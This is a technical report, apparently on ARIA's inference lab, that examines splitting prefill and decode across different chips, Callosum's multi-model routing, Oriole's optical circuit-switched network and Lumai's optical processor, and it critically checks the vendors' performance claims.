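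### Running prefill and decode on different chips

A scheduler is the software that assigns requests to chips. To split a request between two chips, it needs data on the length of the prompt, how much of the prompt is already cached, how long the queues are and which decode chips have free memory. It also has to estimate the length of the answer. It then chooses a chip for each stage, or keeps a short request on one chip because splitting it would save too little.

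The system has to move the KV cache from the prefill chip to the decode chip. The example model stores about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a 10,000-token prompt produces 3.3 gigabytes, or about 26 gigabits. Sending that over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 0.26 seconds. The two invented chips would then finish in about 4.5 seconds, still less than half the time the decode chip would take alone. On a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the transfer would take 2.6 seconds and cancel more than half the saving.

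Good software can hide most of the delay by sending the keys and values from one layer while the prefill chip computes the next. The 0.26 seconds of sending then fits within the 0.7 seconds of prefill, and the decode chip waits only about 3 milliseconds for the last layer. The link still has to carry all the data, so three busy prefill chips would overload it.

Agents make the transfers larger. The median coding request in SemiAnalysis's test had 142,016 tokens of input, whose keys and values would fill 47 gigabytes and take 3.7 seconds to send. Since most of that text repeats earlier input, a decode chip that had kept the old keys and values would need only the new ones. But the prefill chip needs the old ones too, including those for text that the decode chip generated. This is a reason to schedule each session on the same pair of chips, even when others are less busy.

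Chips from different makers may also store the cache differently. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) describes a compatibility module that handles differences in how two vendors' GPUs manage memory and divide up the model. The paper also uses a simulator to choose the number of prefill and decode machines.

### How much the split saves

*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modelled a system with prefill on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, and decode on a rack of Groq's chips. Using the A100 for prefill saved at least 2 milliseconds per prompt token compared with running everything on the Groq rack, while moving the cache added at most 0.21 milliseconds. The mixed system was therefore faster in every case modelled.

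Beating the A100 alone is harder because the A100 does the prefill in both cases, so the time saved in decode has to exceed the time spent on the transfer. Moving the data for a 10,000-token prompt could take 2.1 seconds. If the Groq rack saved 10 milliseconds per answer token, the answer would have to be longer than 210 tokens for the mixed system to be faster. The study still found that the mixed system was faster for most practical workloads, even over a 25-gigabit link. It compared delays, not costs, and a Groq rack contains dozens of chips.

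*PDD* (2026), a study of splitting prefill and decode between data centres, compared accelerators from several unnamed vendors with eight H100s. The prompts had about 64,000 tokens, 90 per cent of them already in the cache, and the answers had 512. One vendor's chips reached 57 per cent of the H100s' throughput in prefill and 39 per cent in decode. Another vendor's chips, tested on a different model, reached 42 per cent in prefill and 56 per cent in decode.

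The H100s were faster at both stages in these two comparisons, but a slower chip can still help by taking the stage where it is less far behind. Suppose the H100s normally spend equal time on prefill and decode, and we add a set of the chips that scored 42 and 56 per cent. If each set handles whole requests, total output rises by 48 per cent. If the new chips do only decode and the H100s do everything else, it rises by 56 per cent. Dividing the work therefore adds only about 6 per cent to the output of the same hardware, before accounting for data transfer.

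Dividing the work would help much more with a more specialised chip. One with 60 per cent of the H100s' prefill speed and three times their decode speed would raise the gain from 6 per cent to 33 per cent. *PDD* reports one chip of roughly this type, moderately competitive in prefill and "vastly superior" in decode. The cluster is therefore more likely to succeed with a specialised decode chip than with a mixture of ordinary GPUs from different makers.

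*Cronus* (2025) explains why mixing strong and weak GPUs is difficult. If the weak GPU does the prefill, users wait longer for the first token, and long prompts with short answers create a queue. If the strong GPU does the prefill, it finishes early and sits idle until the weak one catches up.

In October 2025 EXO Labs demonstrated inference divided between different makers' machines, using two of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers for prefill and an Apple Mac Studio for decode. Tom's Hardware reported a 2.8-fold gain on a benchmark. The software was still experimental, and desktop machines differ greatly from a rack that serves many users.

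*SPAD* (2025) simulated chips designed for each stage. Compared with a simulated H100, the prefill chip was 8 per cent faster on average and cost 52 per cent less, while the decode chip kept 97 per cent of the performance and had a 28 per cent lower power rating. Clusters of these chips cost 19 to 41 per cent less than the baseline for the same performance. That would be a useful saving, but far short of ARIA's 1,000-fold target.

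Engineers could divide the work further. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) notes that decode combines two kinds of work. In attention, the chip reads a separate KV cache for each user, so serving more users at once barely raises the operations per byte. In the feed-forward parts of the model, all users share the same weights, so larger batches do raise the operations per byte. The study considers four separate pools of hardware, two for prefill and two for decode. But data would then cross between pools in every layer instead of once per request, which requires a much faster network.

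Nvidia, too, has started to combine several kinds of accelerator in one system, the Vera Rubin POD, which it announced in March 2026. Artis and colleagues present this as support for their prediction. It also means that the lab's cluster may have to compete with Nvidia's own mixed system as well as with racks of identical GPUs.

### Sending each step of a task to a different model

Callosum's commercial service, Tailored Inference, divides work at a higher level. SiliconANGLE reports that it turns the steps of a task into modules called blocks, sends each block to a suitable AI model, and runs that model on the best chip for it. With an invoice, for example, a small vision model might read the page, ordinary software might add up the figures, and a large model might step in only if the total looked wrong.

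The scheduler has to know how difficult each step is, which earlier steps it depends on, which models can do it well enough, and what each model costs to run on each chip. Callosum's engineers first wrote the scheduling rules by hand, but Bertagnoli said that software now detects how complex a task is and predicts the best model and chip for it. He did not say how often the prediction is right.

Moving the data is easy because the models exchange text. A 10,000-token document takes up about 40 kilobytes, roughly 80,000 times less than its KV cache in the earlier example. But the receiving model has to process the text from the beginning, because different models generally cannot use each other's caches. The scheduler should prefer chips that already hold the right model, because loading 70 gigabytes over a 100-gigabit link takes nearly six seconds.

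Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per step as a large one and gets 80 per cent of the steps right. If a free and reliable check catches the mistakes and the large model repeats those steps, the average cost per step is 10 + 20 = 30 per cent of the large model's. Without such a check, small losses of accuracy compound. In a 20-step task, reducing each step's success rate from 99.5 to 99 per cent reduces the chance of completing the task from 90 to 82 per cent.

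Independent evidence on combining models is mixed. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that groups of different agents consistently recovered more useful information than groups of identical agents using the same amount of computing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested teams in which one model directs others on a web research benchmark. A weaker Anthropic model directing stronger ones scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for a team of only strong models. But mixed teams of OpenAI or Google models did worse than uniform teams.

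### Callosum's published results

Callosum's figures are much larger than those for splitting prefill and decode. The table gives results from Bertagnoli's talk, all compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 working alone. OOLONG is a benchmark in which a model has to combine information from across long texts.

| Task and system | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OOLONG, with Cerebras chips | 5 times as fast | One-seventh |
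| OOLONG, with SambaNova chips | 3 times as fast | One-twelfth |
| Web navigation, with GPT-5.2 and a small vision model | 3 times as fast | About a quarter |

GPT-5.2 cost about $3.75 per OOLONG task, so the Cerebras version would cost about 54 cents and the SambaNova version 31 cents. AI Engineer notes that the talk did not specify how accurate the cheaper systems were on OOLONG, so the saving is hard to judge. In the web navigation test, much of the gain came from giving simple jobs such as zooming to the small model, which would save money on identical GPUs too.

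Some results also come from commercial work. AI Engineer's profile of Callosum, *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence*, repeats the company's report that Round Treasury, a finance software firm, cut the average time to extract data from a document from 15.9 seconds to 2.1. Atomico, the lead investor in the August funding round, reported that financial work on Cerebras chips ran at four times the speed, with 70 per cent lower computing costs and a 10 per cent higher success rate, compared with a single leading model on conventional hardware.

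In every comparison with a single model, Callosum changed both the models and the chips. The price of GPT-5.2 also includes OpenAI's profit margin, so it is a poor guide to what the hardware costs to run. CommonAI could separate the effects of the models and the chips with four tests: one model on identical chips, one model on mixed chips, several models on identical chips, and several models on mixed chips. If the two tests with several models gave similar results, Callosum's software would still be useful, but there would be little reason to build a mixed cluster for it.

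### Software, idle chips and rounding errors

Every new kind of chip adds programming work, because engineers have to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a particular chip, and tune them for each type of model. Supporting five models on four kinds of chip may require 20 sets of tuning, compared with five for a single kind. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) also lists incompatibilities in physical connections, memory and communication software. It warns that when different chips share one operation, the faster ones may have to wait for the slower ones. Splitting prefill from decode largely avoids that problem, because the chips do not work on the same operation.

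AI is making the programming easier. OpenAI used its own coding models to get three unplanned open-weight models running at high performance on its Jalapeño chip within two months. For selected parts of its GPT-OSS models, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Small chip companies can now use similar coding tools, so the shortage of programmers should matter less, though the companies still have to test everything on each chip.

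Specialised hardware also stands idle when demand changes. The invented system with one prefill chip and five decode chips is balanced for 500-token answers. If users switched to 100-token answers, each decode chip would finish in 0.7 seconds, as long as prefill takes, so the prefill chip could keep only one of the five busy. The other four would have to wait or do their own prefill slowly. An operator with thousands of chips can adjust the proportions, but a single experimental rack has few to reassign.

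In *SPAD*'s simulations, reassigning chips after models and workloads changed still left hardware costs 11 to 43 per cent below the baseline. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) instead varies the number of older and newer accelerators in use as demand changes over a day. Its prototype ran on a real cluster of mixed TPUs, Google's AI chips. Switching off idle chips saves electricity but doesn't recover what the owner paid for them.

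Different chips can also give slightly different results for the same calculation, because they round their results and may add numbers in a different order. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of its answer.

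Identical GPUs can do this too, since their software may add numbers in a different order when the number of users changes. For most purposes, a differently worded answer is harmless if it is just as good. The greater danger is a steady loss of quality, for example if the prefill chip stores keys and values in fewer bits than the model needs. CommonAI could detect that by running the same accuracy test on the mixed system and on ordinary GPUs, and repeating the test whenever it adds a new kind of chip.

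## The third cluster: switching data between chips with light

Chips that share a large AI model often have to wait for data from one another. The lab's third cluster will test whether nanosecond optical circuit switching can shorten those waits. Fibre-optic cables already carry much of the data in AI data centres, but electronic switches turn the light into electricity and back. The cluster's network would send light directly from one machine to another and switch it to a new path in nanoseconds, or billionths of a second.

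### Oriole Networks and AMD

The technology partner is Oriole Networks, a start-up that grew out of University College London (UCL) in 2023. Its co-founder George Zervas had led research on optical networks there for more than a decade. The company had raised $35 million and had about 50 staff when the trade site Gazettabyte visited its London office.

Oriole Networks announced in June 2026 that it was "set to deploy" its network, PRISM, in the lab (*Oriole to Deploy World's First AI System with Pure Photonic Network*). PRISM is the unproven part of the system. AMD is supplying Instinct GPUs, EPYC processors and technical help.

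*Oriole Networks deploys photonic AI network in first commercial rollout with AMD* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) suggests by its headline that the system was already in place, but nothing public confirms that it is running. James Regan, Oriole's chief executive, said that the new system was about ten times as large as the last and that data already showed faster performance. He did not share the data or say how many GPUs the system has. In September, ARIA described the cluster's purpose but not its progress.

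Shortly before the June announcement, Gazettabyte reported that PRISM was running in test environments and that Oriole was working with AMD on a trial of a full inference rack. Oriole expects to start selling PRISM in 2027, though it had earlier hoped to have deployable products by the end of 2026.

### Packets and circuits

In an ordinary network, a computer cuts its data into packets and labels each one with its destination address. At the first switch, a transceiver turns the incoming light into an electrical signal. The switch reads the address and looks up which output leads there. If another packet is using that output, the new one waits in a queue. The switch then forwards the packet, and a second transceiver turns it back into light. In a big cluster, a packet may pass through three switches: one near the sender, one in the middle and one near the receiver.

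Packet switching suits unpredictable traffic because any machine can send data to any other at any time. But each switch uses electricity and adds delay. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) puts the delay at tens or even hundreds of nanoseconds per switch. By comparison, light takes about five nanoseconds to travel through a metre of fibre.

An optical circuit switch passes light on without reading the data it carries. A controller reserves a path, the hardware sets it up, and the light travels along it to the receiver without stopping. The network has no queues, so data that cannot leave yet waits in the sender's memory. An optical packet switch is hard to build because optical parts are poor at processing addresses and cannot store enough data for a queue, according to *RAMP* (Ottino, Benjamin and Zervas, 2022).

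### How PRISM chooses a path

RAMP is a network design from Zervas's group at UCL. Oriole has not said how closely PRISM follows it, but both do the switching in modules attached to each machine and leave only passive parts in the middle of the network.

Each PRISM module has a laser that can change colour and a ribbon of fibres to choose from. The fibres lead to a router that uses no electricity. It is made of arrayed waveguide gratings, glass devices that send each colour to a different output. To reach a particular GPU, the module uses the fibre that leads to the GPU's rack and the colour that leads to its position there. It sends the data in a time slot that the controller has reserved.

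The number of colours and paths limits how many machines such a network can connect. With 64 colours, 32 racks in each group and 32 groups, RAMP could connect 64 × 32 × 32, or 65,536 machines. Ottino and colleagues calculated that enough light would still reach its destination in a network of that size, but they did not build one.

### Switching time and message size

A link carries no data while its path is changing. If T is the time spent sending and d is the switching time, the share of time in which the link is useful is

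efficiency = T ÷ (T + d).

A 1-megabyte message takes 20 microseconds to send at 400 gigabits a second. If the network has to set up a new path for each message, the link carries data 0.2 per cent of the time with a switch that takes 10 milliseconds to change paths, and 99.5 per cent of the time with one that takes 100 nanoseconds.

| Message | Sending time | 10 ms switch | 100 ns switch | 10 ns switch |
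|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte | 20 ns | 0.0002% | 17% | 67% |
| 16 kilobytes | 0.33 µs | 0.003% | 77% | 97% |
| 1 megabyte | 20 µs | 0.2% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 3.3 gigabytes | 66 ms | 87% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In the pipeline of gaming cards, each card passed on 16 kilobytes per token, while the KV cache of a 10,000-token prompt took up 3.3 gigabytes. A slow optical switch would therefore be good enough for moving caches between prefill and decode chips, but not for passing single tokens between chips whose connections keep changing.

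According to Gazettabyte's more recent article, PRISM changes paths in 10 nanoseconds and sends data in 100-nanosecond windows, which gives an efficiency of about 91 per cent if every window needs a new path. The site had earlier reported that the laser needed 100 nanoseconds to change colour, which would reduce the efficiency to 50 per cent with one laser per module. RAMP avoids this problem by alternating between lasers, so one can change colour while another is sending. Oriole may do the same or may have found a faster laser.

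### Scheduling, clocks and receivers

The controller has to assign paths as quickly as the modules can change them. Software takes milliseconds, so *PULSE* (Benjamin, Gerard and colleagues, 2020), an earlier UCL design, proposed using hardware instead. Machines send requests to a scheduler, which gives each request a colour of light and one or more 20-nanosecond slots. It plans each 120-nanosecond round while data from earlier rounds is moving, so the planning does not leave the links idle.

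In the team's evaluation, the scheduler achieved up to 93 per cent of the maximum throughput, but data took 0.7 to 1.2 microseconds on average to cross the network. In Fierce Network's *Oriole Networks pushes pure photonic networking for AI data centers*, Regan puts the delay of Broadcom's fastest packet switch at 250 nanoseconds and says Oriole's equivalent "will be" 10 nanoseconds. Passing through three of the Broadcom switches would take 0.75 microseconds if there were no queue. An optical network that changes paths in nanoseconds can therefore still take as long as an electronic one to deliver an unexpected message.

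All the machines must also start each slot at the same time, or the end of one message could collide with the start of the next. PULSE requires their clocks to match to within about 100 picoseconds, the time light takes to travel 2 centimetres along a fibre.

Finally, the receiver has to adjust to each new sender. Conventional receivers can take milliseconds to lock on to a signal, which counts as part of d. A 10-nanosecond switch with a 10-millisecond receiver would be no better than a slow switch. Oriole claims its modules stay synchronised when paths change but has not disclosed how. The lab could test this claim without knowing the method, by measuring how soon usable data arrives after each change.

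### Traffic that a scheduler can predict

Scheduling is easiest when the same exchanges repeat. Training runs one sequence of steps many times, so software can set up the next path while the chips are still calculating. In *Flux*, Troch, Lahmer and colleagues (2026) found that planning around the calculations in this way could make a training step more than ten times as fast as with traditional schedulers for optical switches. That comparison did not include an electronic network.

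Some inference is just as regular. With pipeline or tensor parallelism, data always moves between the same cards. The timing varies with the number of users, but the controller doesn't have to predict which cards will need to communicate.

Mixture-of-experts models are less predictable. Some of their layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and the model chooses a few of them for each token. If the experts are on different chips, the controller can't determine where a token must go until the model has chosen its experts. The model may also choose the same expert for many tokens at once, so one chip can receive far more data than the others.

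Suppose a model has 60 such layers and needs new paths twice in each, first to send tokens to the experts and then to collect the results. If each change took 10 milliseconds, the changes alone would take 1.2 seconds per token. If scheduling and switching together took 1 microsecond per change, the total would be 0.12 milliseconds per token, about 1 per cent of the 10 milliseconds between tokens for a user who receives 100 a second. Reducing the time per change further, from microseconds to nanoseconds, would therefore save these models little more time.

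Engineers have tried to avoid scheduling each message. Sirius, another fast optical network, connects machines in a fixed rotation. In a group of 64, each machine would reach any given partner in only one of every 63 time slots, however much data it had to send. Ottino and colleagues consider this unsuitable for large, uneven flows. *MixNet* (2025) instead predicts which experts will be busy and rearranges its optical paths during training. *ACOS* (2026), a paper on another network design, points out that MixNet still needs electronic switches for the remaining traffic.

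Electronic networks can also handle expert traffic if programmers put in enough work. Oriole Networks' white paper *PRISM* (2025) acknowledges that the Chinese company DeepSeek reduced the effect of congestion with complex pipelining, which lets chips calculate while other data is travelling. CommonAI should compare PRISM with an electronic network tuned this well.

### Google's slower switches

By 2022, Google had used optical circuit switches in its data centres for nearly a decade, according to Urata and colleagues, but these switches take milliseconds to change paths. Tiny mirrors tilt to steer light from any of 136 inputs to any of 136 outputs, and holding a mirror in position takes only tens of milliwatts. The optical switches replaced the top layer of electronic switches. Google did not publish their price but said that they cost less per port than electronic switches of the same capacity.

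Switching takes a few milliseconds, but this does little harm because Google sets the paths at the start of a training job and leaves them unchanged until it ends. *TPU v4* (2023), which describes a supercomputer built from Google's own AI chips, compares the mirrors to a plugboard that connects blocks of 64 chips and can bypass failed units.

Google still uses optical switches in its 2026 systems. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists them among the reliability features of its training chip, the TPU 8t. Optical switches can also connect up to 1,152 of Google's inference chips, the TPU 8i, in one system, according to Converge Digest. A new layout shortens the longest route in a 1,024-chip system from 16 hops to seven, which cuts delays by up to half for traffic from mixture-of-experts models.

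Google has therefore made expert traffic faster with shorter routes, and does not appear to set up a new optical path for every message. It still uses layers of switches in the wider network for its training chips, though Google Cloud says its latest design needs only two layers. Google's experience is good evidence that optical switches can be reliable and save power, but little evidence on whether Oriole's much faster method will work.

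Investors are backing several approaches. In October 2026 Salience Labs, another developer of optical switches, raised $125 million, more than three times Oriole's total (Stanciuc, 2026, *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California*). AMD's venture fund took part, so AMD has not necessarily settled on PRISM, despite its work with Oriole.

### Oriole's figures and the available measurements

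Oriole appears to have published no measurements of a complete system. Its main claims are that PRISM cuts the core network's power use by 81 per cent and GPU idle time from 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

The 81 per cent cut in power comes from a comparison with a reference design, which the white paper illustrates with a cluster of 32,000 machines. That figure covers only the core of the network, while PRISM moves the switching to modules at the edge. If the core used a tenth of a cluster's electricity, the cut would save about 8 per cent of the total.

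The figure for idle GPUs probably comes from training. Oriole's white paper says that network delays can take up 40 to 60 per cent of training time with about 128 machines, and RAMP cites the same range from earlier research. In inference, chips also lose time reading their own memory, which a better network can't prevent. If PRISM did cut idle time from 60 to 1 per cent, the same GPUs would do about two and a half times as much work, a gain the lab should easily detect.

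Faster switches alone would do much less. In the earlier example of eight H100s, each token took 5.8 milliseconds, including 160 exchanges of 20 microseconds each. If every exchange went through a 250-nanosecond switch twice, cutting each pass to 10 nanoseconds would save about 0.08 milliseconds per token, or 1.3 per cent. By Amdahl's law, PRISM can save much more only if it also shortens the rest of the exchange, for example by avoiding queues or using better communication software. Even PRISM Ultra, its planned successor, has a target of 180 nanoseconds from chip to chip, according to Oriole Networks.

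The UCL research includes more detailed results, but the large speed-ups come from simulations. In these, RAMP completed common exchanges 7.6 to 171 times as fast as the alternatives and cut the training time of Megatron, a large language model, by a factor of 1.3 to 16. The simulated network had 12.8 terabits a second per machine, 16 times the capacity of PRISM's network card, so the results are weak evidence of what PRISM will achieve.

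Researchers have measured some of the parts in the laboratory. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an optical amplifier used as a switch operated in 115 picoseconds. In another, 67 per cent of the colour changes between pairs of tunable lasers took less than 20 nanoseconds. A working network must also allow for the slower third, because one late path can delay every chip waiting for the data.

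The lab may also be too small to show PRISM's main advantage. Oriole says PRISM would replace 192 electronic switches and remove 60 per cent of the transceivers in a cluster of 8,000 GPUs. But Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chip carries 102.4 terabits a second, enough for 128 connections at the speed of PRISM's card. One of these chips could connect all the GPUs in a typical rack, leaving no layers of switches for PRISM to remove. A one-rack trial could still check the switching time, the receivers and the software, but CommonAI would need many more GPUs to measure the savings that Oriole expects in large clusters.

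## The fourth cluster: doing the arithmetic with light

The lab's fourth cluster will test a processor that multiplies numbers with beams of light. Light does part of the calculation here, rather than only carrying data as it does in Oriole's network. The technology partner is Lumai, which grew out of optics research at the University of Oxford in 2021. Lumai designed the processor for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the prompt.

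### Lumai's servers in the lab

Lumai announced the deployment on 3 November 2026, two weeks after CommonAI chose its host. ARIA "will deploy" Lumai's Iris servers as the lab's first optical inference platform, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. Lumai's chief executive, Xianxin Guo, described a system of several connected servers in a commercial data centre, presumably Kao Data's. ARIA's page for the lab lists the cluster but gives no start date, number of servers or choice of models.

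The servers are almost certainly Iris Nova, the only one of Lumai's three planned products that is ready. Lumai builds Nova from separate optical components. When it launched Nova in April, it offered the server for evaluation and said it ran two of Meta's open Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (Lumai, 2026). The lab will probably start with these models. In the Lumai blog post *Light Over Silicon*, D'Alessandro (2026) expects the next server, Iris Aura, within about two years and a third, Iris Tetra, after that.

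David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, called Lumai's system the most mature optical platform the agency had evaluated. Bramhavar had already praised the company in its April launch release, six months before the lab announced the deployment. A poor result would therefore embarrass ARIA, which gives CommonAI the same reason to publish its test procedure as it has with Callosum.

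### Multiplying with beams of light

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying a list of inputs by a table of weights. Each output is a sum of products. With inputs of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the output is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2. An optical processor can do this in four steps:

1. Converters turn the digital inputs into electrical signals, which set the brightness of two beams. The beam for 3 is one and a half times as bright as the beam for 2.
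2. Lenses spread each beam across one row of a modulator, a grid of tiny elements that each let through a set share of the light. The element for the weight 0.5 lets through half.
3. More lenses collect the light from each column on a detector. Brightness adds up, so this detector receives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.
4. The detector turns the light into a current, and another converter turns the current back into a digital number.

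Every column has its own detector, so the processor calculates all the outputs at once. Many weights are negative but brightness can't be, so one way to handle them is to store the positive and negative weights on separate elements, measure the light from each set and subtract one reading from the other. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026) describes a different optical design, which encodes the sign in the light wave itself and stores the weights on a grid of microscopic mirrors.

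Lumai's engine can multiply by a table of up to 2,048 × 2,048 weights, according to the company's *Designed for the Inference Era*. The system splits larger tables into pieces that fit.

### How optics could save energy

Multiplying N inputs by an N × N table takes N² products but only N conversions at the start and N at the end. Passing light through a lens uses no electricity, so the products need almost none. The electricity saved therefore grows with the size of the table.

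At full speed, the H100 from the earlier examples uses about 1.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to multiply two numbers and add the result to a sum. Suppose each conversion takes 10 picojoules.

| Inputs (N) | Products | Conversions | Conversion energy per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 32 | 1.25 pJ |
| 256 | 65,536 | 512 | 0.08 pJ |
| 2,048 | 4.2 million | 4,096 | 0.01 pJ |

With 16 inputs, the converters alone use almost as much energy as the GPU, but with 2,048 they use less than a hundredth as much. Lumai's *The Power Of Optical Compute* describes the same rule, in which performance rises with the square of the number of inputs and power rises only in proportion to it. The table leaves out the lasers, the memory and the energy for loading the weights, so a real system would save less.

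### Loading new weights

The count of 2N conversions per token applies only while the weights stay in place. Setting up a table of 2,048 × 2,048 weights means adjusting 4.2 million elements. If the processor then handled only one token, it would make one adjustment for every multiplication and save little or nothing. If it handled 2,000 tokens, the setup would average about 2,100 adjustments per token, fewer than the 4,096 conversions each token needs.

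This is the main reason to use optics for prefill, when the processor can send the whole prompt through one set of weights before loading the next. The 2026 survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites research that found an energy benefit mainly with large models and large batches.

Even in prefill, slow loading could cancel the advantage. The 70-billion-weight model fills Lumai's table about 16,700 times. If one engine processed a billion tokens a second, a 2,000-token prompt would take 2 microseconds per table. Fast commercial mirror devices take roughly 50 microseconds to show each new pattern, which would bring the total for the prompt to 0.87 seconds, three times as long as on an H100. With a modulator that changed in 0.1 microseconds, the prompt would take 0.035 seconds.

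An operator with slow modulators could process 50 prompts together. They would take about 2.5 seconds, compared with 14 on the H100, but no one would get a first token until the whole batch had finished. A second modulator could also load weights while the first was in use. Lumai's product page doesn't give a loading time, but CommonAI could find it by timing one short prompt and then many together.

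### Noise and precision

A digital chip stores numbers exactly, but a number represented by brightness always varies slightly because light arrives as separate photons. If a detector receives n photons on average, the count typically varies by about √n. Distinguishing 256 levels, the range of an 8-bit number, therefore takes roughly 65,000 photons at full brightness, while the 16 levels of a 4-bit number take only about 256. The light itself uses little energy even at 8 bits, but the detector's electronics add more noise, and more precise converters use more power.

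Adding many products makes the problem worse. The exact sum of 2,048 products of 8-bit numbers can need 27 bits. A GPU normally keeps such a sum at high precision until the end, but an 8-bit converter on the detector can record only 256 levels, so small differences disappear. Heat, dust or a slightly misplaced lens can also shift the results, and the errors can build up over a model's 80 layers.

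Language models often tolerate 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and Lumai says it adapts each model's number format to the optics. It describes the precision as "INT4/INT8-equivalent", which doesn't indicate how accurate the answers are. Manufacturing matters too, because variation between optical parts can reduce accuracy. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), a paper on models that analyse images, reports that at one level of variation, a method that allows for it raised accuracy by about 9 per cent.

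### What stays electronic

Lenses and modulators can scale light and add it up, but a language model also needs other operations between the multiplications, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Ordinary chips usually do this work, though *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) explores using devices that combine electronics and optics instead.

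Attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, is also harder to do optically. Burr notes in *What Happens in Prefill?* (2026) that attention has no learned weights and that the computation it requires grows with the square of the prompt's length. An optical processor would have to load each prompt's keys and values in place of the weights.

In the example model, attention makes up about 2 per cent of the arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt and about 57 per cent for a fresh prompt of 142,016 tokens, the median length in SemiAnalysis's coding test. If attention stayed on ordinary chips, even an infinitely fast optical engine could make prefill of the longer prompt only 1.75 times as fast. Lumai presents long prompts as the best use for its servers, so CommonAI should test some.

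The electronics also have to keep the optics supplied with data. At a billion tokens a second, with one byte per number, an engine with 2,048 inputs needs 2 terabytes of data a second and produces results at the same rate. Lumai uses three levels of memory, partly to hold the KV cache. The decode chips also need that cache, so the lab will have to move it between machines, as in the second cluster.

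### The 90 per cent and 50-fold claims

Lumai's figures cover different things, and only one of them comes from a test that the company has described.

| Claim | Compared with | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the computing per watt | Unnamed GPU systems | Prefill on Iris Nova | Lumai's own test |
| At least 16 times the energy efficiency | Systems using only silicon chips | A whole request, with decode on silicon | No test described |
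| 90 per cent less power | GPU systems or "today's solutions" | The accelerator in some places, a whole data centre in others | Stated as a potential in November |
| 50 times the performance | Silicon-only accelerators | The processor | Lumai's roadmap |
| One-tenth of the cost | Conventional GPU systems | Total cost of ownership | What the servers "could" achieve |

The test appears in Lumai's *The Next AI Infrastructure Challenge Is Before the First Token* (2026), a September press release. Ten times the computing per watt means 90 per cent less energy for the same calculation, so the two figures agree. But the release doesn't specify the GPU, prompt length or precision, and it gives no accuracy score, token rate or power reading for Nova.

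A 90 per cent saving in prefill energy is a smaller percentage saving over a whole request. With a 2,000-token prompt, a 500-token answer and twelve users at once, the H100 uses about 200 joules per request for prefill and 700 for decode, so the saving would be 20 per cent of the total. With a 20,000-token report and a 50-token reply, it would be about 64 per cent.

The 16-fold figure is hard to reconcile with Lumai's test. If the optics made prefill 10 times as efficient and decode stayed the same, the whole request could not become 16 times as efficient. The figure must depend on better optics, a more efficient decode chip or both.

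Savings across a data centre would be smaller still. If accelerators used 60 per cent of a rack's electricity, as in an earlier example, and optics cut their consumption by 20 per cent, the rack would use 12 per cent less. A 90 per cent saving would require similar cuts in the ordinary processors, the network and the decode chips.

In April 2025, a year before Nova's launch, Lumai said its accelerator was "designed to" deliver 50 times the performance of silicon-only accelerators on a tenth of the power, according to a release in the National Law Review, *Lumai Secures More Than $10M Investment to Slash AI Processing Costs* (2025). Together, those figures would mean 500 times the computing per watt, far more than the tenfold gain in Lumai's September test. Lumai now says on its home page that it has "a roadmap to deliver 50x the performance", so the 50-fold speed-up is a target for later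 servers.

Lumai is targeting up to 100 trillion operations a second per watt for Aura and Tetra. The H100 from the earlier examples achieves about 1.4 trillion, so the new servers would be about 70 times as efficient. But Nvidia rates its newer B300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for 1,400 watts, or nearly 11 trillion per watt. The new servers would be about nine times as efficient as that chip, and Nvidia will have newer chips by the time Aura is ready.

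Lumai also wants to fit a billion billion operations a second into 10 kilowatts. One engine with a 2,048 × 2,048 table does 8.4 million operations each time it multiplies the whole table. At a billion of these multiplications a second, the system would need about 120 engines. It should be easy to install, since Lumai's servers use air cooling and 10 kilowatts is well within Kao Data's air-cooling limit.

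Cutting power use alone would not bring the cost down to a tenth. In the invented £3 million rack, electricity makes up about 24 per cent of the hourly cost, so a 90 per cent power cut would lower the total by about 21 per cent, from 31p to 25p per million tokens.

Lumai hopes to keep its servers cheap by using components already common in data-centre communications. But assembly is a problem. D'Alessandro says attaching and aligning an optical fibre can take 100 to 1,000 times as long as making the usual electrical connections to a chip. Makers of optical links have the same problem and are investing in automation, which should help Lumai too.

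### Results from other optical processors

If Nova runs a 70-billion-weight model at a useful speed, it is far ahead of most published work. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025) notes that demonstrations have mostly used small models that classify images, and that only a few papers even analyse large language models.

*Light-Bound Transformers* compares its photonic design with Nvidia's A100 on an image model. For the largest version, it reports 45 times the speed and less than a sixth of the energy. The optical stage and its converters still account for most of the remaining delay. Dividing the A100's energy by its running time in that comparison gives an average power of 0.025 watts, but the real chip draws tens of watts even while idle, so the energy saving is poor evidence for what a data centre would gain.

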